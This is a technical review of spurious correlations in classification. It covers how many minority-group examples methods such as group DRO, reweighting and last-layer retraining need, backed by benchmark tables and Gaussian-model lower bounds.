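- **CelebA Blond:** the usual hair-colour task.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue images with or without cancer, in which the colour cast reveals the hospital.
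- **Follicles:** images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the spurious feature.

Both classes contain a minority group in the symmetric versions, but only one does in the asymmetric versions. Follicles has a single version, with 93 training images in its smallest group. The table gives worst-group errors for methods given the true group labels.

| Dataset | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
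|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 98.2% | 95.2% | 49.7% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 88.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 92.7% | 65.9% | 95.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 99.0% | 98.5% | 57.3% |
| Blond, symmetric | 61.8% | 64.2% | 60.6% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 59.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 90.8% | 77.0% | 46.1% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 57.9% | 39.5% | 24.4% |
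| Follicles | 51.9% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

Group DRO had lower worst-group error than reweighting in seven of the nine cases, but higher accuracy averaged over the groups in only five. Its worst-group error was still above 40% in seven cases, so eight images per minority group were rarely enough for either method.

The comparison puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender retrained on the same images used to train the network, which in most cases already labelled all of them correctly. The loss was then close to zero, leaving little for the last layer to learn. They used these images so that every method had the same data, although the researchers who introduced last-layer retraining recommend held-out images. Group DRO could change every layer, but it often needed several hundred passes through the data, compared with a few for retraining.

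Choosing a model was also unreliable because most validation sets had only two images per minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the symmetric Smiling task, group DRO had an error of 95.2% with the true group labels but 59.2% with estimated ones, even though only a fifth of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. An improvement from worse labels suggests that chance played a large part. The study doesn't include a reweighted classifier, so it can't show whether group DRO needs fewer examples than reweighting.

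### Allowing for error in the minority distribution

A few minority examples may also fail to represent their group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to allow for this. For a group of n_g examples, it lets the inputs to the last layer shift by up to ε/√n_g, so smaller groups can shift further. At each step, the algorithm moves an example's last-layer inputs in the direction that raises its loss, brings them back within the allowed distance if necessary, and updates the group weights and the network using the shifted inputs.

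For a linear classifier, we derive that the worst shift lowers an example's score by ε‖w‖/√n_g. Because this reduction grows with ‖w‖, it still matters when training on separable data runs to convergence, and the classifier has to keep its boundary farther from the examples of small groups. In the worked example, we calculate that this lowers the minority error from 26% to about 3% at the largest ε for which the classifier can still fit every shifted example. Inverse-frequency weights with a strong penalty lower it further, to 0.9%.

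Jo and colleagues tested the method on the usual datasets and on versions in which the minority group's images change between training and testing. In shifted Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl and the test images show only seabirds. In shifted CelebA, the blond men wear glasses only in the test images. In a third dataset, of handwritten digits with colour as the spurious feature, the minority digits are rotated by 90 degrees at test time. The table gives worst-group errors.

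| | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Group DRO with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, original | 40.2% | 26.9% | 26.4% |
| Coloured digits, shifted | 72.0% | 34.1% | 28.2% |
| Waterbirds, original | 9.8% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 10.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| CelebA, original | 19.3% | 10.7% | 9.6% |
| CelebA, shifted | 49.7% | 40.2% | 27.9% |

On the original datasets, the extension improves on group DRO by about one point at most. It helps much more when the minority changes, especially on CelebA, where it reduces error by 12 points.

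Wrong labels in the original Waterbirds dataset make group DRO appear to do better on the shifted version than on the original. The original labels three landbird species as waterbirds. After Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, group DRO's worst-group error on the original version fell from 9.4% to 5.9%, below its 8.3% error on the shifted version. Correcting the labels reduced the error by more than the new method did on the original data.

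## Could any method manage with fewer minority examples?

No method could manage with more than slightly fewer minority examples, unless we know something about the features beyond what the training examples show. When the features are equally strong and their directions are unknown, no method can do much better than weighted averaging. With the right prior knowledge, one minority example can be enough, and sometimes none is needed.

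### No minority examples

Suppose the training data contain only majority examples and the two features are equally strong. After multiplication by the label, every example is centred on (u, v), where u is the mean of the first block of coordinates and v the mean of the second. New minority examples will be centred on (u, −v) if the first block is the core feature, and on (−u, v) if the second block is.

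The training data look the same in both cases, so a training method returns the same w. The two minority means are negatives of each other, so the minority errors are Q(t) and Q(−t), where t = w·(u, −v)/‖w‖. These add to one, so at least one is one half or more, however many majority examples there are. If both labels are equally common, this also holds for nonlinear classifiers, because swapping the roles of the features reverses the label of every minority input.

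The argument fails if we know the core feature is stronger than the spurious one. By our calculation, with R_c = 125, the majority direction μ_c + μ_s alone gives a minority error below 1% for any spurious strength up to about 90.

A similar ambiguity can remain even when many training examples contradict the spurious feature. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) gives an example with a binary label and two binary features, one agreeing with the label 75% of the time and the other 85%. The data are a mixture from two sources. In one version, the 75% feature causes the label, and the other feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second version, the 85% feature causes the label, and the other feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. The mixed data have exactly the same distribution in both versions, so no method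 can determine which feature is core from the mixed data alone, even with unlimited examples.

Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured handwritten digits, making either shape or colour the core feature. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test errors.

| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 19.9% |
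| Learning from failures, which gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong | 78.8% | 25.8% |
| EIIL, which guesses the source of each example | 32.8% | 82.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the true sources | 33.6% | 15.3% |

Only the method that was given the sources did well on both tasks. In the Gaussian model, a clear minority example shows which feature is spurious, because the core mean always agrees with the label. In these digits, both features sometimes disagree with the label, so a disagreement doesn't show which one is spurious.

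Knowing the sources helps only if the spurious feature behaves differently across them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that without such differences the core directions can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. Its theory also predicts that a few very different sources can be more informative than many similar ones.

### A perfectly known majority

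The following argument is ours. Suppose we have unlimited majority data and a few minority examples. We then know the majority mean, μ_c + μ_s, exactly. The minority mean is μ_c − μ_s. When the features are equally strong, the two means are orthogonal, because their inner product is R_c − R_s = 0.

If we know nothing else about the directions of μ_c and μ_s, every direction perpendicular to the majority mean is equally plausible for the minority mean. We can learn the minority mean's length from the majority data, but almost nothing about its direction. Classifying the minority is then an ordinary problem with two Gaussian clusters, centred on ±(μ_c − μ_s), and only n₋ training examples.

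The best rule for this problem is the averaging classifier, computed on the minority examples after removing their component along the majority mean. Since no direction was more plausible than another beforehand, the most plausible direction is that of the examples' label-weighted sum, and the plausibility of the others depends only on their angle to it. The resulting minority error is about

Q( R₊ / √(R₊ + d/n₋) ).

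No method, linear or not, can have a lower minority error on average over the possible directions. Setting the error to Q(t) gives

n₋ ≈ t²d / (R₊(R₊ − t²)),

which is of order d/R₊² for strong features. The table compares this minimum with weighted averaging for a 1% error in 100,000 dimensions, assuming an unlimited majority in both cases.

| R_c = R_s | Minimum for any method | Weighted averaging |
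|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,855 | 2,949 |
| 30 | 166 | 184 |
| 125 | 9 | 10 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 |

The gap is wider for weak features. Part of it may be impossible to close, because the minimum is based only on the minority's error, while weighted averaging has to classify both groups.

Minsker and colleagues quote a result that supports this argument. For data without a spurious feature, the best possible worst-case error has the same exponent as the formula above, once R₊ replaces R_c and n₋ replaces n.

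The adjusted interpolator of Lai and Muthukumar also needs on the order of d/R₊² minority examples, but they leave open whether its trade-off between majority and minority accuracy is the best possible. Our argument suggests that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor if the directions are unknown. However, a nonlinear rule can avoid the loss of majority accuracy when the features are strong.

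In the worked example, new majority inputs lie about nine standard deviations from zero along the direction of the average of the 190 majority examples, while new minority inputs lie close to zero. We can therefore classify inputs more than 4.5 standard deviations from zero by their sign along this direction, and all others with the average of the ten minority examples. By our calculation, this gives a majority error of practically zero and a minority error of about 0.7%, compared with 0.9% in both groups for weighted averaging.

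### Lower bounds without the Gaussian model

Chatterji and colleagues ask how much majority data can help if we assume very little about the distribution. In their theory, each input is a single number between 0 and 1. They measure excess error, the test error above the lowest achievable, on test data in which the groups are equally common.

In their first setting the two groups are the two classes, and each class has a density that can't change faster than the input does. For any method, the worst-case excess error is at least

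1 / (600 n₋^(1/3)),

however large the majority is. Even if we know the majority class's density exactly, we still have to find out where the minority class is denser.

In their second setting, the same input has the same label probabilities in both groups, but the groups tend to occupy different parts of the interval. The overlap τ is 1 if the groups have the same input distribution and 0 if they share no inputs. The lower bound becomes

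1 / (200 (n₋(2 − τ) + n₊τ)^(1/3)).

Majority examples therefore help in proportion to the overlap. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the two groups contribute equally to the bound when the overlap is about 2% (our calculation), and the minority examples contribute more when it is lower.

The proof divides the interval into K pieces and makes a randomly chosen label slightly more likely in each. Because label probabilities can change only gradually, the more likely label has an advantage of order 1/K. Detecting this advantage takes about K² examples per piece, or K³ in total. If the groups don't overlap, the n₋ minority examples are enough to detect it in at most about n₋^(1/3) pieces of the minority's part of the interval. Guessing in the other pieces adds an excess error of order 1/K, so with K of order n₋^(1/3), the excess error is of order n₋^(-1/3).

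Undersampling matches this rate. Chatterji and colleagues balance the groups, divide the interval into about n₋^(1/3) pieces, and predict the more common label in each. The excess error is at most a constant times n₋^(−1/3), so no other method can reduce the worst-case excess error by more than a constant factor, provided that the overlap is small in the second setting.

The bounds are more useful for their scaling than for their values. With 1,000 minority examples, the first guarantees only that the excess error is at least 0.017 percentage points. Neither setting includes the Gaussian model with a spurious feature, where the same input can have different label probabilities in the two groups. The cube-root bound also falls much more slowly than the error under the Gaussian rule. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples, while doubling the minority in the worked example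 cuts the error from 0.9% to 0.06%.

Stronger assumptions give faster rates, but these still depend on the minority count. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) proves upper bounds on excess error that are inversely proportional to the expected size of the rare class. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) compares undersampling with oversampling, which adds copied or synthetic minority examples. Its bound for undersampling has a larger leading term because undersampling discards majority data. Its bounds for oversampling have an extra term for the mismatch between the added examples and the true minority distribution, so oversampling still requires real minority examples.

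#### Adding cats or dogs

Chatterji and colleagues also varied the size of each group in an experiment with CIFAR10 photographs. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, kept a fifth of them for validation, and trained networks to tell cats from dogs. They then added only dogs, only cats, or both in the original ratio of five to one. The test set had 1,000 of each.

Adding dogs raised accuracy by about six percentage points with either weighted cross-entropy or a weighted VS-loss. Adding cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both was less than two points better than adding dogs alone. The pattern was similar with group DRO.

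Adding only dogs also makes the classes more equal in size, so that result alone doesn't show whether the number of dogs or their share matters. But accuracy also rose when the ratio stayed at five to one, which suggests that the number itself matters. The groups were classes, so the experiment doesn't test a spurious feature directly.

### Knowing which coordinates are core

A method can get far below these counts only by using some knowledge of the features' structure. *An Impossibility Result for High Dimensional Supervised Learning* (2013) considers Gaussian classes with unknown means and covariances when the number of signal dimensions grows faster than the number of labelled examples. The worst-case error of every learning method then tends to at least one half, even if the best possible error is close to zero. Methods can do better only on a vanishingly small subset of the possible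 distributions, so they need strong assumptions, such as sparsity.

Knowing which coordinates belong to the core feature would help most, because we could then delete the others and learn the core mean from the majority alone. If half of the 100,000 coordinates in the worked example are core, averaging 190 majority examples over those coordinates gives nearly zero error in both groups with no minority examples (our calculation).

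People can sometimes supply this knowledge. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), annotators labelled features of an image network as core or spurious for a given class. The network's last layer had 2,048 features, too many to inspect for every class, so the annotators looked only at those that best predicted the class. The paper warns against removing all the spurious features, because in some classes they correct mistakes made by the core ones.

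### Sparse features

If only a few coordinates carry any signal, we can find them from the data. The simulations of Lai and Muthukumar are an extreme case, because each mean vector has only one nonzero coordinate. In the worked example that coordinate equals 11.2, while the largest of 100,000 noise values is typically about 4.5. When we multiply a single minority example by its label, the core coordinate is near +11, the spurious one is near −11, and the rest are much closer to zero.

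By our calculation, one minority example is thus enough for a method that looks for large coordinates. Weighted averaging needs ten for an error of 1% because it treats all directions alike and so can't take advantage of sparsity. Lai and Muthukumar ask whether a method that doesn't favour short weight vectors could improve on theirs, and for sparse features such a method can.

If only a small share of the coordinates carry signal, a method can use majority examples to find them and so need fewer minority examples. Suppose the same total signal is spread evenly over 1,000 of the 100,000 coordinates, so that each of the 1,000 has a mean of 0.5. In the average of 190 majority examples, these coordinates are about seven standard deviations from zero, so nearly all of them stand out. We then need minority examples only to learn which of them reverse. With d reduced to about 1,000, one minority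 example gives a minority error of practically zero.

Sparsity also helps when there are no labels. *Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation* (2013) studies how well the best method can separate two unlabelled Gaussian clusters whose means differ in only s coordinates. It derives how the error depends on s, the dimension, the sample size and the signal.

However, sparse features aren't always easy to find. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search can recover a sparse core direction from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can do so from the same number. The claim about fast algorithms depends on an unproven assumption that a related search problem is hard. In the Gaussian examples above, each relevant coordinate is correlated with the label, so simple averages reveal it and this difficulty doesn't arise.

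### A subspace found without labels

We also need fewer minority examples if we know that the minority mean lies in a particular K-dimensional subspace, because we can ignore the noise in every other direction. K then replaces d, so the number needed is of order K/R₊². At R_c = R_s = 10, knowing a 1,000-dimensional subspace lowers the minimum for a 1% error from 1,855 examples to 19 (our calculation).

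Published results for data without a spurious feature show the same effect. *Interpolating Discriminant Functions in High-Dimensional Gaussian Latent Mixtures* (2022) studies inputs generated from K hidden variables plus noise. It cites a best possible excess error proportional to K/n + 1/ξ, where ξ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The number of input coordinates doesn't appear separately in this rate. An interpolating classifier can reach the rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the input has at least about n²/K coordinates.

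Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can have a similar effect. For such noise, Minsker and colleagues replace d in the worst-case rate with an effective number of dimensions, the sum of the squared noise variances divided by the square of the largest variance. If 100 directions have variance 1 and 99,900 have variance 0.01, the effective number is only about 110 (our calculation). The signal must then be strong relative to the largest variance.

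Unlabelled data can reveal a suitable subspace. In the Gaussian model with equally strong features, unlabelled inputs vary most along the majority mean and second most along the minority mean. With a 5% minority and R₊ = 250, the variance along the minority mean is 13.5, compared with 1 in a pure noise direction. We calculate that 10,000 unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the minority direction so well that, once we know its sign, the minority error is practically zero.

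Those inputs include about 500 from the minority, so the method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of minority examples. We could also use pretraining data from another source if the same two features vary in that data.

Labels improve accuracy little when the signal is strong. *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (2019) gives the best possible accuracy for estimating the means of two Gaussian clusters with opposite means when there are no labels. If the mean's length exceeds both 1 and √(d/n), the estimation error is of order √(d/n), the same as with labels, except that the sign of the mean remains unknown.

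### When only the sign is missing

The missing sign is the same ambiguity as in the case with no minority examples. Exchanging the core and spurious features turns μ_c − μ_s into μ_s − μ_c, which is the same direction with the opposite sign. To settle it, multiply each minority example by its label and measure its component along the known direction. This component has mean √R₊ or −√R₊ and standard deviation 1. If we add up the components and take the sign of the total, the chance of choosing wrongly is

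Q( √(n₋R₊) ).

The dimension doesn't appear in this formula. In the worked example, a single minority example is almost certain to give the right sign. Even with features as weak as R_c = R_s = 1, the chance of a wrong choice is 7.9% with one minority example and 0.7% with three (our calculation).

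## Do these rules hold for features learned by neural networks?

The rules apply most directly when we freeze a network's features and train only its last linear layer. The inputs to that layer then take the place of x in the Gaussian model, and their core and spurious strengths are fixed. While the rest of the network is still learning, both strengths change, and a strong spurious feature can stop the network from learning the core feature at all.

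### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned the frozen case into a practical method. They first train the whole network normally, without group labels. They then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on validation images, keeping every image in the smallest group and cutting the other groups to the same size. They repeat the fit with ten random subsets and average the weight vectors, which uses some of the images that a single subset would leave out. The table gives their results as errors.

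| | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, retrained | Average, original last layer | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| CelebA | 53.1% | 11.7% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| MultiNLI | 34.1% | 25.3% | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| CivilComments | 44.4% | 29.9% | 7.9% | 12.8% |

Retraining works because the network has already learned the core feature, and only its last layer relies too heavily on the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by testing Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group error of 26.2% on ordinary test images but 6.3% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any minority images, the errors were 61.6% and 6.0%. They also found that a network's output for an image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background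 separately, which is how a linear classifier combines the two features in the Gaussian model.

These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, so they may have learned about birds from it. To avoid this, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and the bottom picture was the core feature, which was harder to learn. When the top picture always agreed with the label, the networks got every minority example wrong. A new last layer could recover the core feature if the bottom picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training examples contradicted the pattern, a new last layer could recover the core feature from the car and truck photographs too.

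A new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers have dropped. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report that networks drop some key attributes before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The Gaussian rules also assume that the features were fixed before anyone drew the examples for the last layer. Reusing the network's own training images violates this, because the network has already adjusted their features to fit their labels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out images work significantly better than reused ones. Groups of equal size seem less essential, since *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that retraining can help even when the held-out images are an imbalanced subset of the training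 set. Its experiments didn't support the initial hypothesis that held-out data counteract neural collapse, the tendency of training examples' features to cluster tightly around their class averages.

### Effective dimension and core strength

The smallest group has 133 images in the standard Waterbirds validation set and 182 in the CelebA validation set. A subset balanced across the four groups therefore has 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. The attribute contradicts the label in half of these images, so n₋ is 266 for Waterbirds and 364 for CelebA, both smaller than the last layer's 2,048 inputs.

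We can put these counts and the errors after retraining into the undersampling formula, Q(R_c/√(R_c + d/(2n₋))), and solve for the core strength. The answer depends on how many of the 2,048 dimensions carry noise that matters, so the table gives our calculations for the two extremes. These estimates are rough because the formula describes the averaging classifier rather than penalised logistic regression.

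| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Core strength if d = 2,048 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Error floor if d = 2,048 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Core strength if d is very small | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Error floor if d is very small | 7.1% | 11.7% |

Halving the number of retraining images would raise the Waterbirds error from 7% to about 11% if d is 2,048, but would make almost no difference if d is very small.

The evidence favours a small d. When Chaudhuri and colleagues cut the 2,048 inputs to four directions, the error after balancing barely changed. If noise in the other directions mattered, removing them should have lowered the error much more, unless they also carried some of the core signal. Stromberg and colleagues counted only three effective directions for a CelebA task. The 6.3% error on grey backgrounds corresponds to a core strength of about 2.3, close to the small-d estimate.

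If so, a few hundred minority images are enough for these features, and collecting more would help less than improving the features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features of different networks. They found that ordinary training produces features nearly as good as those from group DRO. They used what they learned to reach worst-group errors of 3% on Waterbirds and 8% on CelebA. By our calculation, these errors require core strengths of at least 3.5 and 2.0 in the Gaussian model. The floor Q(√R_c) therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset.

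### Larger models and balanced classes

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned entire pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters on the same four benchmarks, without early stopping. They balanced the classes instead of the groups, so training needed no attribute labels.

On CelebA and CivilComments, giving the smaller class more weight or sampling it more often helped at first, but with longer training, worst-group accuracy collapsed to about its level without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the minority group in the smaller class, whose examples they saw far more often. The collapse also resembles the linear result that weighting loses its effect on separable data.

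Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse, but whether it helped depended on which class contained the minority examples. On CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so discarding examples of other hair colours raised their share of the data. On Waterbirds, the 184 landbirds on water belong to the larger class. Cutting that class by a factor of 3.31 left about 56 of them (our calculation), and worst-group accuracy fell.

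LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a mixture, discarding only part of the larger class and sampling the smaller one more often to make up the difference. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), but discarding alone remained best on CelebA (74.1%). They could choose between the methods without attribute labels by comparing worst-class accuracy.

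Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when trained with suitable class balancing. The gain was up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, larger models did no better or did worse.

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger reweighted networks did worse, but their experiments compared small networks of different widths. In the linear theory, a larger model has more noise coordinates but the same core and spurious strengths. We think a larger pretrained network may also have a stronger core feature, which would lower both the floor and the number of minority examples it needs. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the information ratio may be favourable on Waterbirds and CelebA but leave the question open.

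### The first steps of training

When the features aren't frozen, the network's early behaviour still follows a linear rule. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a network with one hidden layer trained on the squared loss. Each input is a core vector plus a spurious vector plus Gaussian noise. The numbers of examples and hidden units must both be at least d^(1+α), for some constant α between 0 and ¼.

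Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The core feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length times its class's share of the data. The spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared length times the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. For two equal classes with a minority share of π, and noise of variance 1, their formulas simplify to

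spurious contribution / core contribution = (1 − 2π)R_s/R_c.

The spurious feature dominates when this ratio is above 1. At a 5% minority share, this happens when R_s is more than 1.11 times R_c, which is also the threshold for the unweighted averaging classifier. The thresholds match because early training approximates that classifier (our comparison).

Yang and colleagues use this early difference to find the minority examples without attribute labels. They cluster the examples by the network's output in the first few epochs, then sample from the small clusters more often.

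Their second theorem concerns a later time, when the linear model that the network imitates has converged. It uses each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is the standard deviation of its noise divided by its length. If the classes are balanced and the minority share tends to zero as the data grow, the core feature contributes at most about

√2 × (spurious noise-to-signal ratio) / (core noise-to-signal ratio)

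to the output on a majority example, where the target is ±1. In the notation of the Gaussian model, this is √(2R_c/R_s). The network therefore almost ignores a noisy core feature when the spurious feature is much cleaner. With R_c = 1 and R_s = 100, the limit is 0.14.

The theorem holds only if the minority share vanishes. We calculate that with the same strengths but a constant share of 5%, least squares with unlimited data gives the core feature a contribution of 0.17, which is above the theorem's limit.

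### A core feature that starts with no linear signal

A neural network can learn a core feature that a linear classifier can't detect, but the Gaussian model can't represent such a feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies the simplest example. Each input has d coordinates equal to +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The third coordinate agrees with the label except in a minority share π of the examples, and the remaining coordinates are random. Neither of the first two coordinates alone is correlated with the label, so the core strength is zero for a linear classifier on the raw input.

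LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at each step. Their theorem requires:

- a minority share much smaller than 1/log d
- a learning rate η much smaller than 1/log³ d
- more than order log⁵ d hidden units
- very small initial weights
- a batch much larger than d log⁶ d divided by the squared length of a hidden unit's initial weight vector.

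After about log(d)/η steps, or slightly fewer for some initial weights, the network's error tends to zero on majority examples and to 100% on minority examples as d grows.

An earlier result showed that when the data has no spurious feature, the same kind of network learns XOR from d times a power of log d examples. The new theorem shows that with one, the network fails at essentially that sample size. If the initial weights are smaller, it fails even with far more data.

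A large minority count doesn't prevent the failure. If π is 1/log² d, we calculate that the network sees many more than d minority examples in total. Undersampling to equal numbers of majority and minority examples would make the third coordinate uninformative and leave the plain XOR task, so it should succeed if enough data remains.

The network fails because it learns the spurious feature first. The third coordinate is correlated with the label, so its weights begin to grow exponentially almost at once. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. Before they catch up, the network already classifies the majority examples with high confidence, so those examples contribute little to the gradient and the XOR weights nearly stop growing.

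The minority examples still contribute to the gradient, but the theorem assumes that they are too rare to matter during this period. With a constant minority share, the network's confidence in the spurious feature levels off at log-odds of about ln((1 − π)/π), the same value that logistic regression gives a visible attribute. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of a single idealised hidden unit shows the XOR weights then growing at a rate of

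2π(1 − π) ln((1 − π)/π)

per unit of training time. This is 0.28 at a 5% minority share and 0.09 at 1%, so the core feature takes about three times as long to overtake the spurious one at the smaller share (our calculation).

They don't prove this for a whole network, but simulations with 100 dimensions agree with it. When the minority share was large enough, some hidden units learned XOR while others kept the spurious feature, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Last-layer retraining depends on this because it needs units that have learned the core feature.

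### Examples with easy and hard core features

The minority-count rule treats all examples in a group as interchangeable, but some birds are much harder to recognise in photographs than others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) measures this difficulty for each training example.

An example's loss in ordinary training is a poor measure, because it mainly reflects the background. For very wide networks, Fazla and Hashemi prove that early in training the expected loss is below ln 2 on the majority and above ln 2 on the minority, provided that

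(spurious strength) × (2 × majority share − 1) > core strength.

This is again the threshold of the averaging classifier.

They therefore train two networks. The first learns mostly the spurious feature, because they give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. The second trains on the same images, with the log of the first network's output added to its own, so it has to learn what the spurious feature doesn't explain. They measure the difficulty of an example's core feature by its average loss in the second network. For the 100 hardest Waterbirds images, these scores were close to those from a network trained on the birds alone (cosine similarity 0.92).

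To build a subset of the training data, they take the examples that are hard for the first network, which are mostly minority examples, and fill the rest with majority examples. For larger subsets, they choose the majority examples with the easiest core features, since hard core features encourage reliance on the spurious feature. For smaller subsets, they choose majority examples across the whole range of difficulty to preserve variety. The table gives worst-group errors. Each subset contains 10% of the training data.

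| | All data, classes balanced | Random subset | Group-balanced subset | Fazla and Hashemi's subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 18.9% | 37.9% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Coloured digits | 43.4% | 98.2% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| MetaShift | 26.9% | 34.0% | 29.9% | 20.6% |
| UrbanCars | 34.0% | 48.9% | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Unlike Fazla and Hashemi's subset, the group-balanced subset needs attribute labels. The two subsets give similar errors on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, so most of the gain there probably comes from balancing the groups. Fazla and Hashemi's subset does clearly better on MetaShift, another photo dataset, where the choice of examples seems to matter as well. The gap on coloured digits is less certain, because the group-balanced result had a standard deviation of 14 points.

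### Where real features depart from the Gaussian model

If the groups have different covariances, equal weights no longer give them equal errors, and Q(√R_c) is no longer the lower bound for both. LaBonte and colleagues measured the variance of each group's last-layer features along the direction in which they vary most. Within a class, this variance was larger for the minority group than the majority in nearly every case, even after class balancing. The class with the largest ratio of minority to majority variance usually also had the largest accuracy gap. Suppose a classifier's mean score is the same in both groups and the majority error is 2.3%. If the minority's scores have twice the variance, its error is 7.9% (our calculation).

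*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives the errors of two groups with different covariances in high-dimensional ridge regression. The model predicts numbers rather than classes, so it doesn't give a corrected minority-count rule. In one case, some coordinates vary only in the minority group, so majority examples can't help to learn the weights on them. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, majority examples supply half of the core signal. The minority error peaks at model sizes that depend on the ratio of features to examples, and in some settings a gap between the groups remains however large the model becomes.

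Wrong labels raise the number of minority examples needed. In the earlier example with 1% of labels wrong, mislabelled majority examples make up 16% of the recorded minority. For the averaging classifier with inverse-frequency weights, the spurious contributions still cancel exactly, but the core signal is 16% weaker. We calculate that in high dimensions, this classifier therefore needs about 42% more recorded minority examples to reach the same error.

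Label noise in one group doesn't necessarily raise that group's error, though. Subramonian and colleagues coloured digits red or green at random, then changed the training labels of 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colours had very different errors, but a single network had similar errors on both, because it could learn the shapes from the more accurately labelled red digits.

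Groups can also differ in difficulty because the correct rule differs between them, in which case equal group sizes are not enough to make the errors equal. Subramonian and colleagues show that a shared model can have a larger error gap between the groups than two separate models, even when the groups are equally large and there is no spurious correlation. This effect persists in very large models when there are more features than examples. A strong penalty or short training removes the extra gap, but the groups may still have unequal errors.

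Finally, the core and spurious mean vectors may overlap instead of being perpendicular. This raises the floor and brings the spurious strength back into the error of the weighted averaging classifier. Let r be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. As long as |r| is at most √(R_s/R_c), the lowest possible worst-group error is

Q( √(R_c(1 − r²)) ).

For R_c = 4, R_s = 16 and r = 0.5, the floor rises from 2.3% to 4.2%. With unlimited data, inverse-frequency weights still make the averaging classifier point along μ_c, but μ_c now includes part of the spurious direction, so the classifier's worst-group error is 50%. Least squares with equal group weights mostly corrects for the overlap and has an error of 5.2% (all calculated here).
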